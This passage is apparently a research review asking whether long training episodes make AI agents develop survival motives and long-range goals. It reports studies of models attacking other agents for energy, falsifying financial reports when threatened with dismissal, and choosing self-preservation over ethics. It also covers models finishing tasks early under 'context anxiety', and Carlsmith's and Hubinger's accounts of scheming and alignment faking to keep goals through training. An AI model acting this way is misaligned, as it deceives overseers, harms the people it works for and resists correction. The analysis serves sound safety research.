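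An agent can renew its context window through compaction, but each summary may lose details. A run of four million tokens, with compaction every 80,000 tokens, would need about 50 summaries. Suppose an important detail has a 95% chance of surviving each one. The chance that the agent still has it is about 60% after ten summaries and 8% after 50. The longer the run, the more the agent's success depends on what it wrote down early. Training with compaction is the clearest case of rewarding agents for looking after something they will need later, and this begins as soon as an episode is longer than one context window.

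An agent can also save information in files, which compaction leaves untouched. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, often did this without being asked. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) how the model wrote summaries and lists of changes for its own later use. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, performance fell because the notes left out details the model later needed. The model sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

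More notes don't necessarily help. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per vending run and accumulated around a dozen overlapping notes, including two named "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

### Finishing early when context seems short

Cognition also noticed that Sonnet 4.5 summarised its progress and tried to finish quickly when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise.

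Reminders at the start of the prompt didn't stop the behaviour, so Cognition had to add them at the end as well. Cognition also switched on a version of the model with a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then worked normally.

With the larger window, the model could use up to 200,000 tokens and didn't take the shortcuts. This helps to rule out a crowded context as the cause, although models often do worse when they have a lot of text to process. The shortcuts apparently depended on how much room the model estimated it had left. However, Cognition gives no success rates for this comparison, and its software may have differed in other ways from the software Anthropic used in training.

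One possible cause is that training rewarded the model for finishing before its context ran out. An agent that reaches the limit without submitting an answer typically gets no reward, however good its work was, while a hurried answer might get some. After many such episodes, we would expect the model to speed up when little context remains, much as the one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. On this account, the learned behaviour did harm in Devin because the model's estimate of its remaining context was wrong.

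In a social media thread, *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg (2025) offers a different explanation. He suspects that Anthropic trained the model to work inside Claude Code, its coding tool. Claude Code compacts its context near the limit and passes information between agents in files, so a model trained there would learn to summarise near the limit and write things to files. In other software, these habits would look like anxiety.

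These explanations can both be partly true, since a model can learn a routine because the routine earns reward. If Sonnet 4.5 learned to respond to shortage, it should also become more careful when it is short of money, time or disk space. If it learned the routines of one tool, the behaviour should appear only when context runs short, and should change when a developer trains the model in different software. Cognition's other observations fit either explanation. The model ran many commands at once while its context was nearly empty, and became more cautious and wrote more notes near the limit.

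Context anxiety is relevant to the survival argument because the habit persisted where it no longer helped, and the argument's last premise requires a motive to persist in this way. But an animal that runs short of food normally looks for more, whereas Sonnet 4.5, when it ran short of context, mostly tried to finish its task with what it had left.

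## Self-maintenance

An agent that works on a computer for long enough may have to free disk space, restart a crashed program or renew an expired password before it can continue. These chores resemble eating and drinking, since neglecting them eventually stops everything else. But an agent could do them for two different reasons. It might free disk space because a full disk would stop it from finishing its task, in which case it would have no reason to do so once the task was done. Or it might be rewarded for keeping the disk from filling up, in which case it would carry on even without a task.

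Long episodes could plausibly teach an agent to maintain itself as a means to finishing its task. But the survival argument's last premise requires something closer to hunger, which works more like a reward of its own, because an animal doesn't eat in order to finish some other job.

### Reward for staying in balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, the theory that Keramati and Gutkin developed, describes exactly how upkeep could be the source of reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides what to reward. In this theory the reward depends on the state of the animal's body. Each internal variable, such as energy or water, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive D is the distance of the body's current state H from all the set points together:

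D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how much large deviations count. If both equal 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for eating, drinking or anything else is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

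r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and 8 units short of water. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. If it drinks 8 units of water, the drive falls to 6 and the reward is 4. If it eats 6 units of food, the drive falls only to 8 and the reward is 2. If it eats the same food after drinking, the drive falls from 6 to 0 and the reward is 6, so thirst had made the food less rewarding. Needs also compete in real animals, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

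If the animal then drinks another 3 units, it overshoots the set point and gets a reward of −3. It also loses reward by doing nothing. If it had rested at the start and lost one more unit of each, its drive would have risen from 10 to about 11.4. The animal therefore can't collect reward forever by eating, or avoid losses by lying still. By contrast, a coding agent gets as much reward for its thousandth correct patch as for its first, and loses nothing by being idle.

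The theory only works if the animal discounts future rewards. Without a discount, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that goes straight from a drive of 10 to 0 earns 10. One that first lets its drive rise to 40 earns −30 and then 40, for the same total of 10, although it may have come close to dying. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per step, the detour earns −30 + 0.9 × 40 = 6, which is less than the 10 from the direct path.

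Language-model training usually sets the discount factor, γ, to 1. A developer who only added a homeostatic reward would therefore give the agent no reason to stay in balance during the episode, as long as it recovered by the end. To give it one, the developer would also have to discount the reward, penalize large deviations separately or end the episode when they occurred.

Animals also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received ethanol every day after a cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature at first, but the effect gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

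The animals' response weakened after four sessions without ethanol, so it continued only briefly after it stopped being useful. Their set point for temperature, which evolution had provided, presumably lasted. A language model's weights normally stay fixed in ordinary use, so if training left it with a habit of unnecessary upkeep, the habit wouldn't fade through disuse as the animals' response did.

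### When upkeep starts to matter

Language-model agents don't normally have set points, so long episodes would have to reward upkeep as a means to the task. Suppose something essential to the agent's work fails at random, once every 100 hours on average. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/100)

The table gives this chance for a single run and for a group of eight, the number of attempts that Liufu and colleagues compare.

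| Episode length | Chance of failure in one run | Chance that at least one of eight runs fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 38% |
| 1 week | 81% | nearly 100% |

If none of the eight runs in a group fails, comparing them can't teach the model to prevent failures. With half-hour episodes, about 96% of groups would have no failures. With week-long episodes, nearly every group would contain a failure, but in about 19% of groups all eight runs would fail. If a failure meant a score of zero, the model would learn nothing from those groups either.

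Upkeep also takes time. Suppose a ten-minute check at the start prevents the failure for the rest of the episode, and a failure destroys all the agent's work. Without the check, the expected loss in an episode of T hours is roughly T × T/100 hours of work, because both the chance of failure and the amount of work at risk grow with the episode's length. The expected loss exceeds ten minutes when the episode is longer than about 4.1 hours. On average, the check saves about 21 minutes of work in a six-hour episode and about 137 hours in a week-long one.

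Because the loss grows with the square of the episode's length, even time-consuming upkeep soon becomes worthwhile as episodes get longer. If a check takes four times as long, the episode length at which it becomes worthwhile only about doubles, to a little over eight hours.

Other failures happen at a predictable time. If an agent has 100 gigabytes of free disk space and its log files use two gigabytes an hour, it runs normally for 50 hours and then stops working. Lengthening the training episode from six hours to 48 would teach the agent nothing about this problem, but in a 60-hour episode it would have to deal with it.

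### Who keeps the agent running

These calculations give the chance that something goes wrong, but the agent may not have to deal with it. The company that trains the agent supplies the power and replaces faulty machines, and its software can restart an interrupted run from a saved state. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio similarly argues that somebody can unplug a computer or take an axe to it, but it isn't at risk of dying as long as it has electricity, and it feels no hunger or thirst.

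Developers have good reason to handle upkeep themselves during training, because a hardware fault unrelated to the model's decisions only adds noise to the comparison between attempts. It makes sense to repeat or exclude the affected run instead of scoring it as zero. An agent could then train on week-long episodes, each with an 81% chance of hardware failure, and never score higher for preventing one.

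Longer episodes create pressure for self-maintenance only if developers leave some upkeep to the agent and neglecting it lowers the score. If software automatically restarts a crashed database, the agent doesn't need to learn to restart it. If the agent has to restart the database but the final tests don't use it, restarting it wastes time. The bankruptcy rule in Vending-Bench 2 meets both conditions, because an agent that stops paying its daily fee can't earn anything more.

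Longer episodes might lead developers to leave more maintenance to the agent, particularly if customers want agents that can repair their own tools. But a failed week-long run wastes 336 times as much computing time as a failed half-hour run, so developers would also have a much stronger incentive to prevent failures themselves. Animals get little or no such outside help, however long they live.

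When a computer agent seems to be maintaining itself, it is often maintaining its tools. If its program stops, another copy of the model can often continue from the saved files. The agent therefore has a reason to keep good notes but little reason to keep that particular program running.

### Hunger in a fifteen-minute game

Upkeep can matter in very short episodes if a designer makes the agent responsible for it. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game based on Minecraft. The player's levels of food, water and rest fall over time. The player can restore them by eating cows or fruit, drinking from lakes, and sleeping where monsters can't attack. If any level reaches zero, the player starts to lose health, and it dies when its health runs out. The next episode starts in a newly generated world.

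An episode lasts at most 10,000 steps. Hafner's agents completed a million steps in under 24 hours on one graphics processor, including the time they spent learning, so a full episode took less than 15 minutes. It still contained a hundred times as many actions as the coding episodes of Liufu and colleagues. For self-maintenance, the important measure of an episode's length is how often the agent's needs run down before it ends. Even a 15-minute episode can include many periods of hunger if the designer makes the food level fall quickly.

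After 50 million steps of training, one agent had learned to hide in caves at night to avoid zombies. It sometimes dug a cave of its own and closed the entrance with stones. It also occasionally planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit, which gave it a steady supply of food.

Crafter rewards some of this upkeep directly. The agent gets one point the first time in each episode that it reaches each of 22 achievements, which include drinking, eating and waking up after sleep. It also loses 0.1 points for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every one recovered. Dying carries no further penalty. Losing all nine health points lowers the score by 0.9, less than the value of one achievement, so an early death lowers the score mainly by preventing further achievements. After the agent's first drink in an episode, drinking again helps only by protecting its health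 and keeping it alive.

Hafner also tested agents that received none of these rewards. One of them, Plan2Explore, sought situations where it expected to learn something new. It drank in 49% of episodes, compared with 9% for an agent that acted at random. Hafner links Plan2Explore's behaviour to longer survival, which would make it a clear case of an agent maintaining itself in order to achieve something else. However, it ate cows in fewer than 1% of episodes, as did the random agent, and it may have drunk only because drinking was something new to try.

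Agents in Crafter learned to drink and find shelter in episodes that reset within minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from length. Hafner contrasts the game with earlier ones in which the player could often survive by doing nothing. Most tasks for language-model agents are like those earlier games. A coding agent that sits idle for a week may fail its task, but it is in no worse condition at the end. Extending the week to a month wouldn't change that unless the designer also added something that runs down.

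The experiments also don't show that the agents acquired a general motive to survive. They learned to stay alive in one game, where doing so earned reward, and Hafner didn't test them in a game where it earned none.

### Survival behaviour without survival training

Some language models already behave as if they wanted to stay alive, though nobody is known to have trained them in a survival environment. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for resources. The world was a 30 by 30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 from each source, and died if it ran out. Agents could share energy, reproduce using 150 units, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included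 these rules but gave the agents no goal.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Neither could last much beyond 20 steps unless it got energy from the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

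The paper's abstract attributes attack rates above 80% to the strongest models, but only GPT-4o reached that level. The newer GPT-4.1 never attacked, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4, so the results don't support a simple link between ability and aggression.

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models complied in every trial. The researchers then put a poison zone in the way and warned the agents that entering it would soon kill them. Compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It fell from 50% to 33.3% for GPT-4o-mini and to 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three models still complied every time.

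Dying might have prevented the agents from finishing the task, so they may not have faced a choice between the task and survival. The three models that always complied made only about half as much progress northwards as they had on the safe route. If agents died on the way, even one with no interest in survival would have had little reason to enter the poison. A clearer test would guarantee that the agent could reach the treasure but would die immediately afterwards. An agent that stayed alive only as a means to its task would then go for the treasure.

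The samples also seem to have been very small. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. That would be a drop from five attacks in six trials to one, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

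Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the fall may point to a genuine survival instinct, since GPT-4o attacked less when the situation was only a game. But the result fits at least as well with a model that imitates what a person or fictional character would do in the situation described. The prompt mentions dying and killing, and one agent apologized to its victim before attacking, as a desperate character in a film might. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" is an unlikely cause. However, the agents could still recognize a familiar story about starvation.

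The researchers trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. They leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns. If the models are imitating, the experiment doesn't support the argument from length, because a model can learn to imitate this behaviour from text without long episodes.

Imitation could still supply self-protective behaviour for training to strengthen. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in at least some attempts. If a few agents protect themselves because characters in stories do, and this helps them score better on the task, the behaviour will become more common. Long episodes might then strengthen a tendency that came from imitation.

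A larger study found similar behaviour in more realistic settings. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, had four models each prepare a company's annual financial reports five times, and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All the reports were accurate for the two profitable years, but 14 of the 20 reports for the last loss-making year showed a false profit. The threat of dismissal could explain this, but so could a tendency to tell the board what it wanted to hear, since the comparison was with profitable years.

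Lu and colleagues then gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios in which they had to choose between behaving ethically and preserving themselves. The prompt asked each model to write one thought to show users and an "inner" thought to hide from them, and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose self-preservation in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones.

These inner thoughts are poor evidence of a hidden motive, because asking for a concealed thought invites the model to invent a character with something to hide. One Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, with self-preservation in 25.3% of its public thoughts and 1.3% of its inner ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose self-preservation in its inner thoughts, but refused to answer in about two-thirds of cases.

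The study also looked inside the models for a persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, in this case self-preservation. Self-preserving choices became more common as activity along the vector increased, and the researchers could influence the choices by adjusting that activity. This is better evidence that such a trait affects the models' behavior than their own accounts are. But it doesn't show where the trait came from, because a model could have learned it from novels and news stories just as easily as from having to survive.

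### Whether the need has to be real

Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man think that a machine must be vulnerable to have motives of its own. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), they object that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation, as living things do. A machine that regulated its own condition might acquire a source of motivation and something like feelings by which to judge its actions. They propose using ideas from soft robotics to build such machines.

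On this view, the hunger in Crafter is only a number the designer labelled "food". In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) make this criticism of earlier systems, which kept arbitrary "homeostatic" values within a range while their own operation was never at risk. They wanted a network whose decisions could damage its ability to make further decisions.

Their network learned to recognize handwritten digits. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the current digit could alter the network's learning rate, which controls how much the network changes in response to each example. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and those from 0 to 4 lowered it, but the network could accept or reject the effect. It tested both choices on recent images and picked the one that gave more correct answers. A series of bad choices could leave it learning too slowly or too erratically to recover.

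The researchers made the environment unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that a 0 might be labeled "nine" and a 9 "zero". With a swap every 100 images, a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable network continued to improve. Without swaps, the vulnerable network did slightly worse.

It is doubtful that vulnerability caused the improvement. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with standard methods that adjust learning automatically, so the benefit may come from having an adjustable learning rate. In their published pseudocode, the rate changes according to the label the network gives a digit, even if that label is wrong. A misread digit therefore has the effect the network predicted, which removes much of the danger. The designers also wrote the rule for accepting or rejecting digits, so the network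 didn't have to acquire a motive to look after itself.

A broader objection is that a reinforcement learning algorithm responds to reward and can't tell a real need from a simulated one. The Crafter agent built shelters although its hunger was only a number. Even in animals, relieving a need doesn't always reinforce the behaviour that relieved it. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, where they could taste it, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs, although both relieved thirst. Real vulnerability may matter for feeling and consciousness, which are Damasio's main interests, without being necessary for self-maintaining behaviour.

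It is also unclear what a vulnerable machine would be like. *Artificial Life, Feeling Machines, and the Text of Deconstruction* (2023) questions what would result from building biological principles into machines. Man and colleagues acknowledge the danger of robots that put their own preservation first. They suggest giving the robots more feelings, so that the robots can also understand the interests of others. This remedy is speculative, and a developer who wants a coding agent could avoid the problem by leaving out the drive for self-preservation.

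Language-model agents may already have a weakness of the kind Man and colleagues had in mind. If an agent omits an important error from the summary it writes during compaction, it may make worse decisions afterwards, including about what to keep in the next summary. Restarting the agent from the same summary wouldn't help, because the summary would still omit the error.

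## Pressure to plan far ahead

We can't judge how far ahead an agent plans by how long it works. An agent that looks after its tools and notes can keep working for a long time, but it may spend that time on one small job after another. A program that checks a website every minute for a year never has to look further ahead than the next check, while a chess program may consider the next 20 moves and finish in under a second.

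Planning is also different from having a goal that outlasts the episode. In the online shop that resets after a simulated year, an agent that accepts a loss in March so that it can sell more in December is planning, but it is still working towards the balance on the last day. If it also cared how the shop did in later years, it would have a goal that no reward in training depends on. The survival argument requires long episodes to reward planning, and it becomes much more worrying if they also produce goals that reach beyond the episode.

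### A year in business

In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents run a simulated online shop for 365 days. The simulation uses demand records for 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. An agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and can offer up to 50 products at once. It can act every 12 simulated hours, or 730 times in all. Refunds and bad reviews arrive well after the decisions that led to them, so the agent has to connect them with products it chose earlier. Its score is its net assets at the end.

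The researchers tested eight models in two kinds of agent software, running each combination three times. The best combination used Qwen3.7-Max and ended with 59,460 yuan on average. That was 27.3% of the average for three people who had never run an online shop, who ended with 217,610 yuan.

Many agents did less and less as the year went on. The winning Qwen3.7-Max agent acted on 62% of its chances early in the year, but only 37% towards the end. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, and then did nothing to the shop on 355 of its remaining 523 chances.

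Making many tool calls wasn't enough either. In the simpler software, GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257 tool calls, close to the human average of 8,311, but ended with less than a fifth as much money. *MerchantBench* concludes in its online summary that "long-running does not necessarily mean long-horizon".

Some agents did act on expectations about the future, but those expectations were wrong. On day 282, one Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places in its shop, with 83 days still to go. Stopping would have been sensible with three days left, since a new product needs time to attract customers. The agent corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and it went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

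However, a good result in this shop may not require much long-range planning. The shop orders each product from the supplier only after a customer has bought it, so an agent could do fairly well by offering whatever is selling this week and replacing it when demand falls. A simple rule-based program did roughly that, checking the shop once a day and filling empty places from the daily market report. It ended with 24,480 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations of model and software.

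The people followed the seasons better. In June, the average product in their shops was in higher demand than 56% of the catalogue, and in December and January this rose to over 80%. They may have known in advance what sells in winter, but they could also have noticed the change as it happened. The gap between the agents and the people is good evidence that agents lose track of their task in long runs, but weaker evidence about their ability to plan.

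*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test in which agents do buy stock in advance and bargain with suppliers. Over a simulated year, GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million on average, a 14-fold increase. A gain of that size can still be far below what people achieve. In *MerchantBench*, the same model multiplied its starting money by 14 to 18, depending on the software, while the human beginners multiplied theirs by 73.

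The bargaining results are better evidence of whether the agents used their experience. Suppliers set their prices by fixed rules, so an agent that found a good price in March could start from it in October. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the agent negotiated lower prices as the year went on. The model that improved most, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, comes from the team that built the benchmark.

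The agents may have failed at record-keeping more than at planning. Once an agent's context passed 120,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest part, and the agent could save only 20 notes outside the context. An agent that didn't write down the March price couldn't use it in October. Either way, hundreds or thousands of turns in one business weren't enough to make most agents behave as if early purchases could help later ones.

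### Learning to keep going

These benchmarks tested finished models. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied the effect of longer training in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained a small language model to operate a computer by typing commands, using about 59,400 recorded runs by a stronger model as examples to imitate. Each version of the small model trained on the same runs but saw a different amount of each one, from roughly the first 4,000 tokens to the first 16,000. The researchers gave each version eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

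| Tokens used from each run | Successful attempts | After at least one error | Without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 27 |

Students that saw more of each run recovered from errors more often. This makes sense, because the recorded repairs tend to come late in a run, and a student that sees only the beginning has no repairs to copy. But error-free successes rose by an even larger proportion, so part of the improvement was in general ability. The clearest case of recovery is a task in which the agent can repair an old Fortran program only after a build fails. The student with 12,000 tokens succeeded in three of eight attempts and the one with 16,000 in seven, though even this difference could be due to chance.

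The longest examples also taught the model to continue when it should have stopped. In a task to collect data from a website, the student with 16,000 tokens often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and kept correcting it, sometimes breaking the program. It succeeded five times out of eight, whereas the student with 8,000 tokens succeeded every time. On a text-editing task, the student with 16,000 tokens succeeded three times, compared with five for the student with 8,000, and its average run took 23 rounds of interaction instead of 13.

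Much of this drawback seems avoidable. When Dang and colleagues trained first on 8,000 tokens and then continued with all the suitable longer examples, the number of successes at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 123. Choosing the examples to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability raised it to 126.

The study used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and its longest examples are short compared with a day of work. It still shows how a habit of continuing after an error can be mistaken for commitment to a distant goal. The student model that kept adjusting a finished program was not giving anything up for a later benefit, and a model with more foresight would have stopped.

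OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes persistence on a much larger scale, in an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Previous models stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle in their environment, but this one often kept trying. Some of its actions were unwanted, and OpenAI paused access to it, then restored limited access with a system that monitors whole runs.

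More unwanted behaviour in longer runs doesn't by itself imply longer-term goals. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted in any hour, the chance that it does so at least once is about 0.05% in half an hour and 15% in a week, even if its goals stay the same. According to OpenAI, the model was also pursuing goals that people had given it.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts. After the company trained the model to remember them, the model followed them for longer. Long runs therefore don't automatically make an agent better at remembering its initial instructions, which is a separate skill that developers can train. The result is encouraging for safety, but it also fits the pattern in the simulated shops, where agents kept working after losing track of something important.

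### A week or a month of reward

In June 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a podcast interview with Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind and was giving his own views. Shah used the length of training to argue against the common fear that developers will accidentally reward deception and that the resulting models will try to take power from people.

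Shah agrees that training could easily reward deception by accident, but he doubts that this would lead a model to try to take over the world. He argues that developers will not run reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". The most natural prediction is then that a model learns to do whatever gets it a high score by the end of that period, including cheating. Taking over the world is a poor way to get a high score that soon. It makes sense mainly for a model with much longer-term goals, which such training does not directly reward.

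The written summary of the episode states that reinforcement learning currently runs over a week at most. In the transcript, however, Shah is guessing about what developers will do, and he says "maybe". This matters if we use his figure as evidence, because the summary makes his guess sound like a report on current practice from someone inside a large AI company. Neither version includes data to support the figure.

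The core of Shah's argument is the earlier break-even calculation, applied to influence instead of the 10-hour tool. If every episode ended after one week, training would discourage a plan that takes three days and makes up for that time only after six weeks.

But calendar time may be a poor measure of the horizon. At the earlier example's pace of about 18 hours per simulated year, an episode of one real week could cover nine simulated years. From the agent's perspective, the reward would then depend on consequences years ahead, even though the episode stayed within Shah's one-week limit. Whether a model trained this way would also plan over real years is unknown. It might learn only that reinvesting early makes money grow in a simulated shop.

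A grader can also score an agent's work by effects it expects after the episode ends. Suppose an agent spends a one-hour episode writing a business plan, and the grader scores the plan by its expected profit over the next five years. The agent gets a higher reward for accepting losses in the first year if the grader expects later profits to more than make up for them. Short episodes can therefore reward long-range planning directly, provided the grader's forecasts are reasonably accurate. This weakens both Shah's reassurance and the claim that pressure to plan far ahead requires longer episodes.

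### Goals that reach past the episode

Shah acknowledges that a model trained to be deceptive on short tasks might generalise this to long ones, but he doesn't consider this the default. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how it could happen. Carlsmith defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later. A model that cares only about its score in the current episode has no reason to do this, because power gained after the episode can't raise that score. To scheme, it would need a goal that extends beyond the episode.

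Whether a goal reaches beyond the episode depends on which definition of "episode" we use, and Carlsmith gives two. The intuitive episode is the unit a person would naturally pick out, such as one game or one task. The incentivized episode is the period over which training pushes the model to care about results. The two differed in the game that Krueger and colleagues studied, where selection among agents rewarded benefits that arrived a round later than the designers intended.

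Carlsmith describes two ways a model could develop goals that extend beyond the episode. In one, the model develops such a goal without thinking about training. For example, an agent that runs a company for a week and is rewarded for profit could learn to want profit by the end of the week, or to want profit with no time limit. Both goals lead to nearly the same actions in most episodes, so training may not determine which one the model learns.

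The two goals sometimes conflict. Suppose the company can sell its delivery van for a profit of 5 this week, but will lose 20 next month without it. An agent that wants profit by the end of the week sells the van, and an agent with the longer-term goal keeps it and gets a lower score. If training includes many choices like this, it pushes against the longer-term goal. Carlsmith discusses searching for such cases and training on them, a form of adversarial training. If the choices are rare, the longer-term goal may survive because it rarely lowers the agent's score.

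The other route depends on the model understanding its own training. A model that knows it is in training, and that wants something in the more distant future, may try to score well so that developers keep it and use it. Training would then put no pressure on the model to drop the long-term goal, because the goal motivates a high score. The agent would sell the van despite wanting to keep it. Adversarial training doesn't help much against this, since the model gives the right answer in every test.

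Neither route requires long episodes. In both, the goal extends past the training horizon because training doesn't measure anything there. Long episodes might still make such goals more likely, since an agent that has to keep a company profitable for a year gets more practice at pursuing long-term goals. But they also make these goals easier to detect in one respect. With year-long episodes, the score includes next month's loss from selling the van, so training can reward keeping it.

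Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that long-horizon training is the most serious route to misaligned AI. He reasons that a company would pay a lot for an AI that could act as a chief executive, so developers have reason to train models on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. On such tasks, he says, acquiring resources and power helps with almost any goal.

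An agent has to pursue its goals consistently to do well at these tasks. Hubinger thinks current models mostly draw on characters they learned from human text, and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning only selects among these characters. He expects that enough reinforcement learning on long-horizon tasks will build a new kind of agent. Most agents with long-term goals would want to look well-behaved during training so that training doesn't change those goals. Once a model does this, rewarding it for results no longer puts pressure on its underlying goals, which can drift in any direction.

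A model with long-term goals may not fake good behaviour. Most goals that we could write down might lead it to do so, but training doesn't pick goals at random. It starts from a model that has learned human values and manners from text, and developers also train the model to accept correction. They can inspect its reasoning and internal activity too, so training needn't depend on results alone. It is unclear whether these influences would withstand strong rewards for gaining resources.

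Hubinger doesn't claim that it will fail. At the beginning of 2024, he gave a 20–25% chance that this kind of training would lead to catastrophe, the highest of the three risks he considered. In 2025, he still thought that developers had done little training of this sort and hadn't really encountered the problem. He gives Vending-Bench as an example of where training is heading. It is only a test, but he argues that training a model on such a task would reward it for acquiring resources and preserving itself.

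Shah and Hubinger disagree less than they seem to. A risk of 20–25% is compatible with Shah's view that long-term goals are plausible but not the default. Both also treat the time horizon of the training tasks as central. They differ mainly in how long they expect those tasks to become, and even there both could be right, because a simulated vending business could have the long horizon Hubinger expects without taking more real time than Shah expects.

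Another reply to Shah is that training episodes may already last for weeks, which would put them near the upper end of Shah's range. OpenAI's report on the long-running model refers to actions that may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks", but this describes the model at work, and the report doesn't give the length of a training episode. OpenAI may well train on runs of a week or more, but an agent can also work for much longer than the episodes it trained on. After imitation training, for example, KLong already worked for longer than its later training episodes allowed.

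### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Shah and Hubinger both rely on a link between long horizons and power. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues formalized it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their framework, a situation gives an agent power if the agent could earn a lot of reward from there under many different reward functions, which are rules that assign a reward to each state of the environment. Having money is a familiar example of power, since money is useful for most things that people might want.

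The theorems compare choices that leave different numbers of options open. In a simplified example that shows why the horizon matters, an agent can switch itself off or carry on. If it carries on, it passes through d intermediate states, one per step, and can then choose one of three final states to stay in. Each state, including being off, gives a reward per step that we draw at random between 0 and 1. The agent has access to all these rewards and maximizes its total reward over an episode of T steps.

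Switching off gives the agent one random reward throughout, which averages 0.5. Carrying on also averages 0.5 per step on the way, but then the agent can take the best of three random rewards, which averages 0.75. The share of reward functions for which carrying on is better works out as

P = 0.5 × d/T + 0.75 × (T − d)/T

for any episode that is at least d steps long. The table gives the result when the agent needs 1,000 steps to reach the choice.

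| Length of the episode | Reward functions that favour carrying on |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps or fewer | 50% |
| 2,000 steps | 62.5% |
| 10,000 steps | 72.5% |
| Endless, with almost no discount | close to 75% |
| Endless, with γ = 0.995 | about 50.2% |

In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the options come too late to affect the total reward, so reward functions are as likely to favour switching off as carrying on. As episodes get longer, more reward functions favour carrying on. Their share levels off at 75% because there are only three final states. With 99, it would level off at 99%. A discount factor of 0.995 removes nearly all of the effect, even if the episode never ends, because it gives rewards 1,000 steps away almost no weight.

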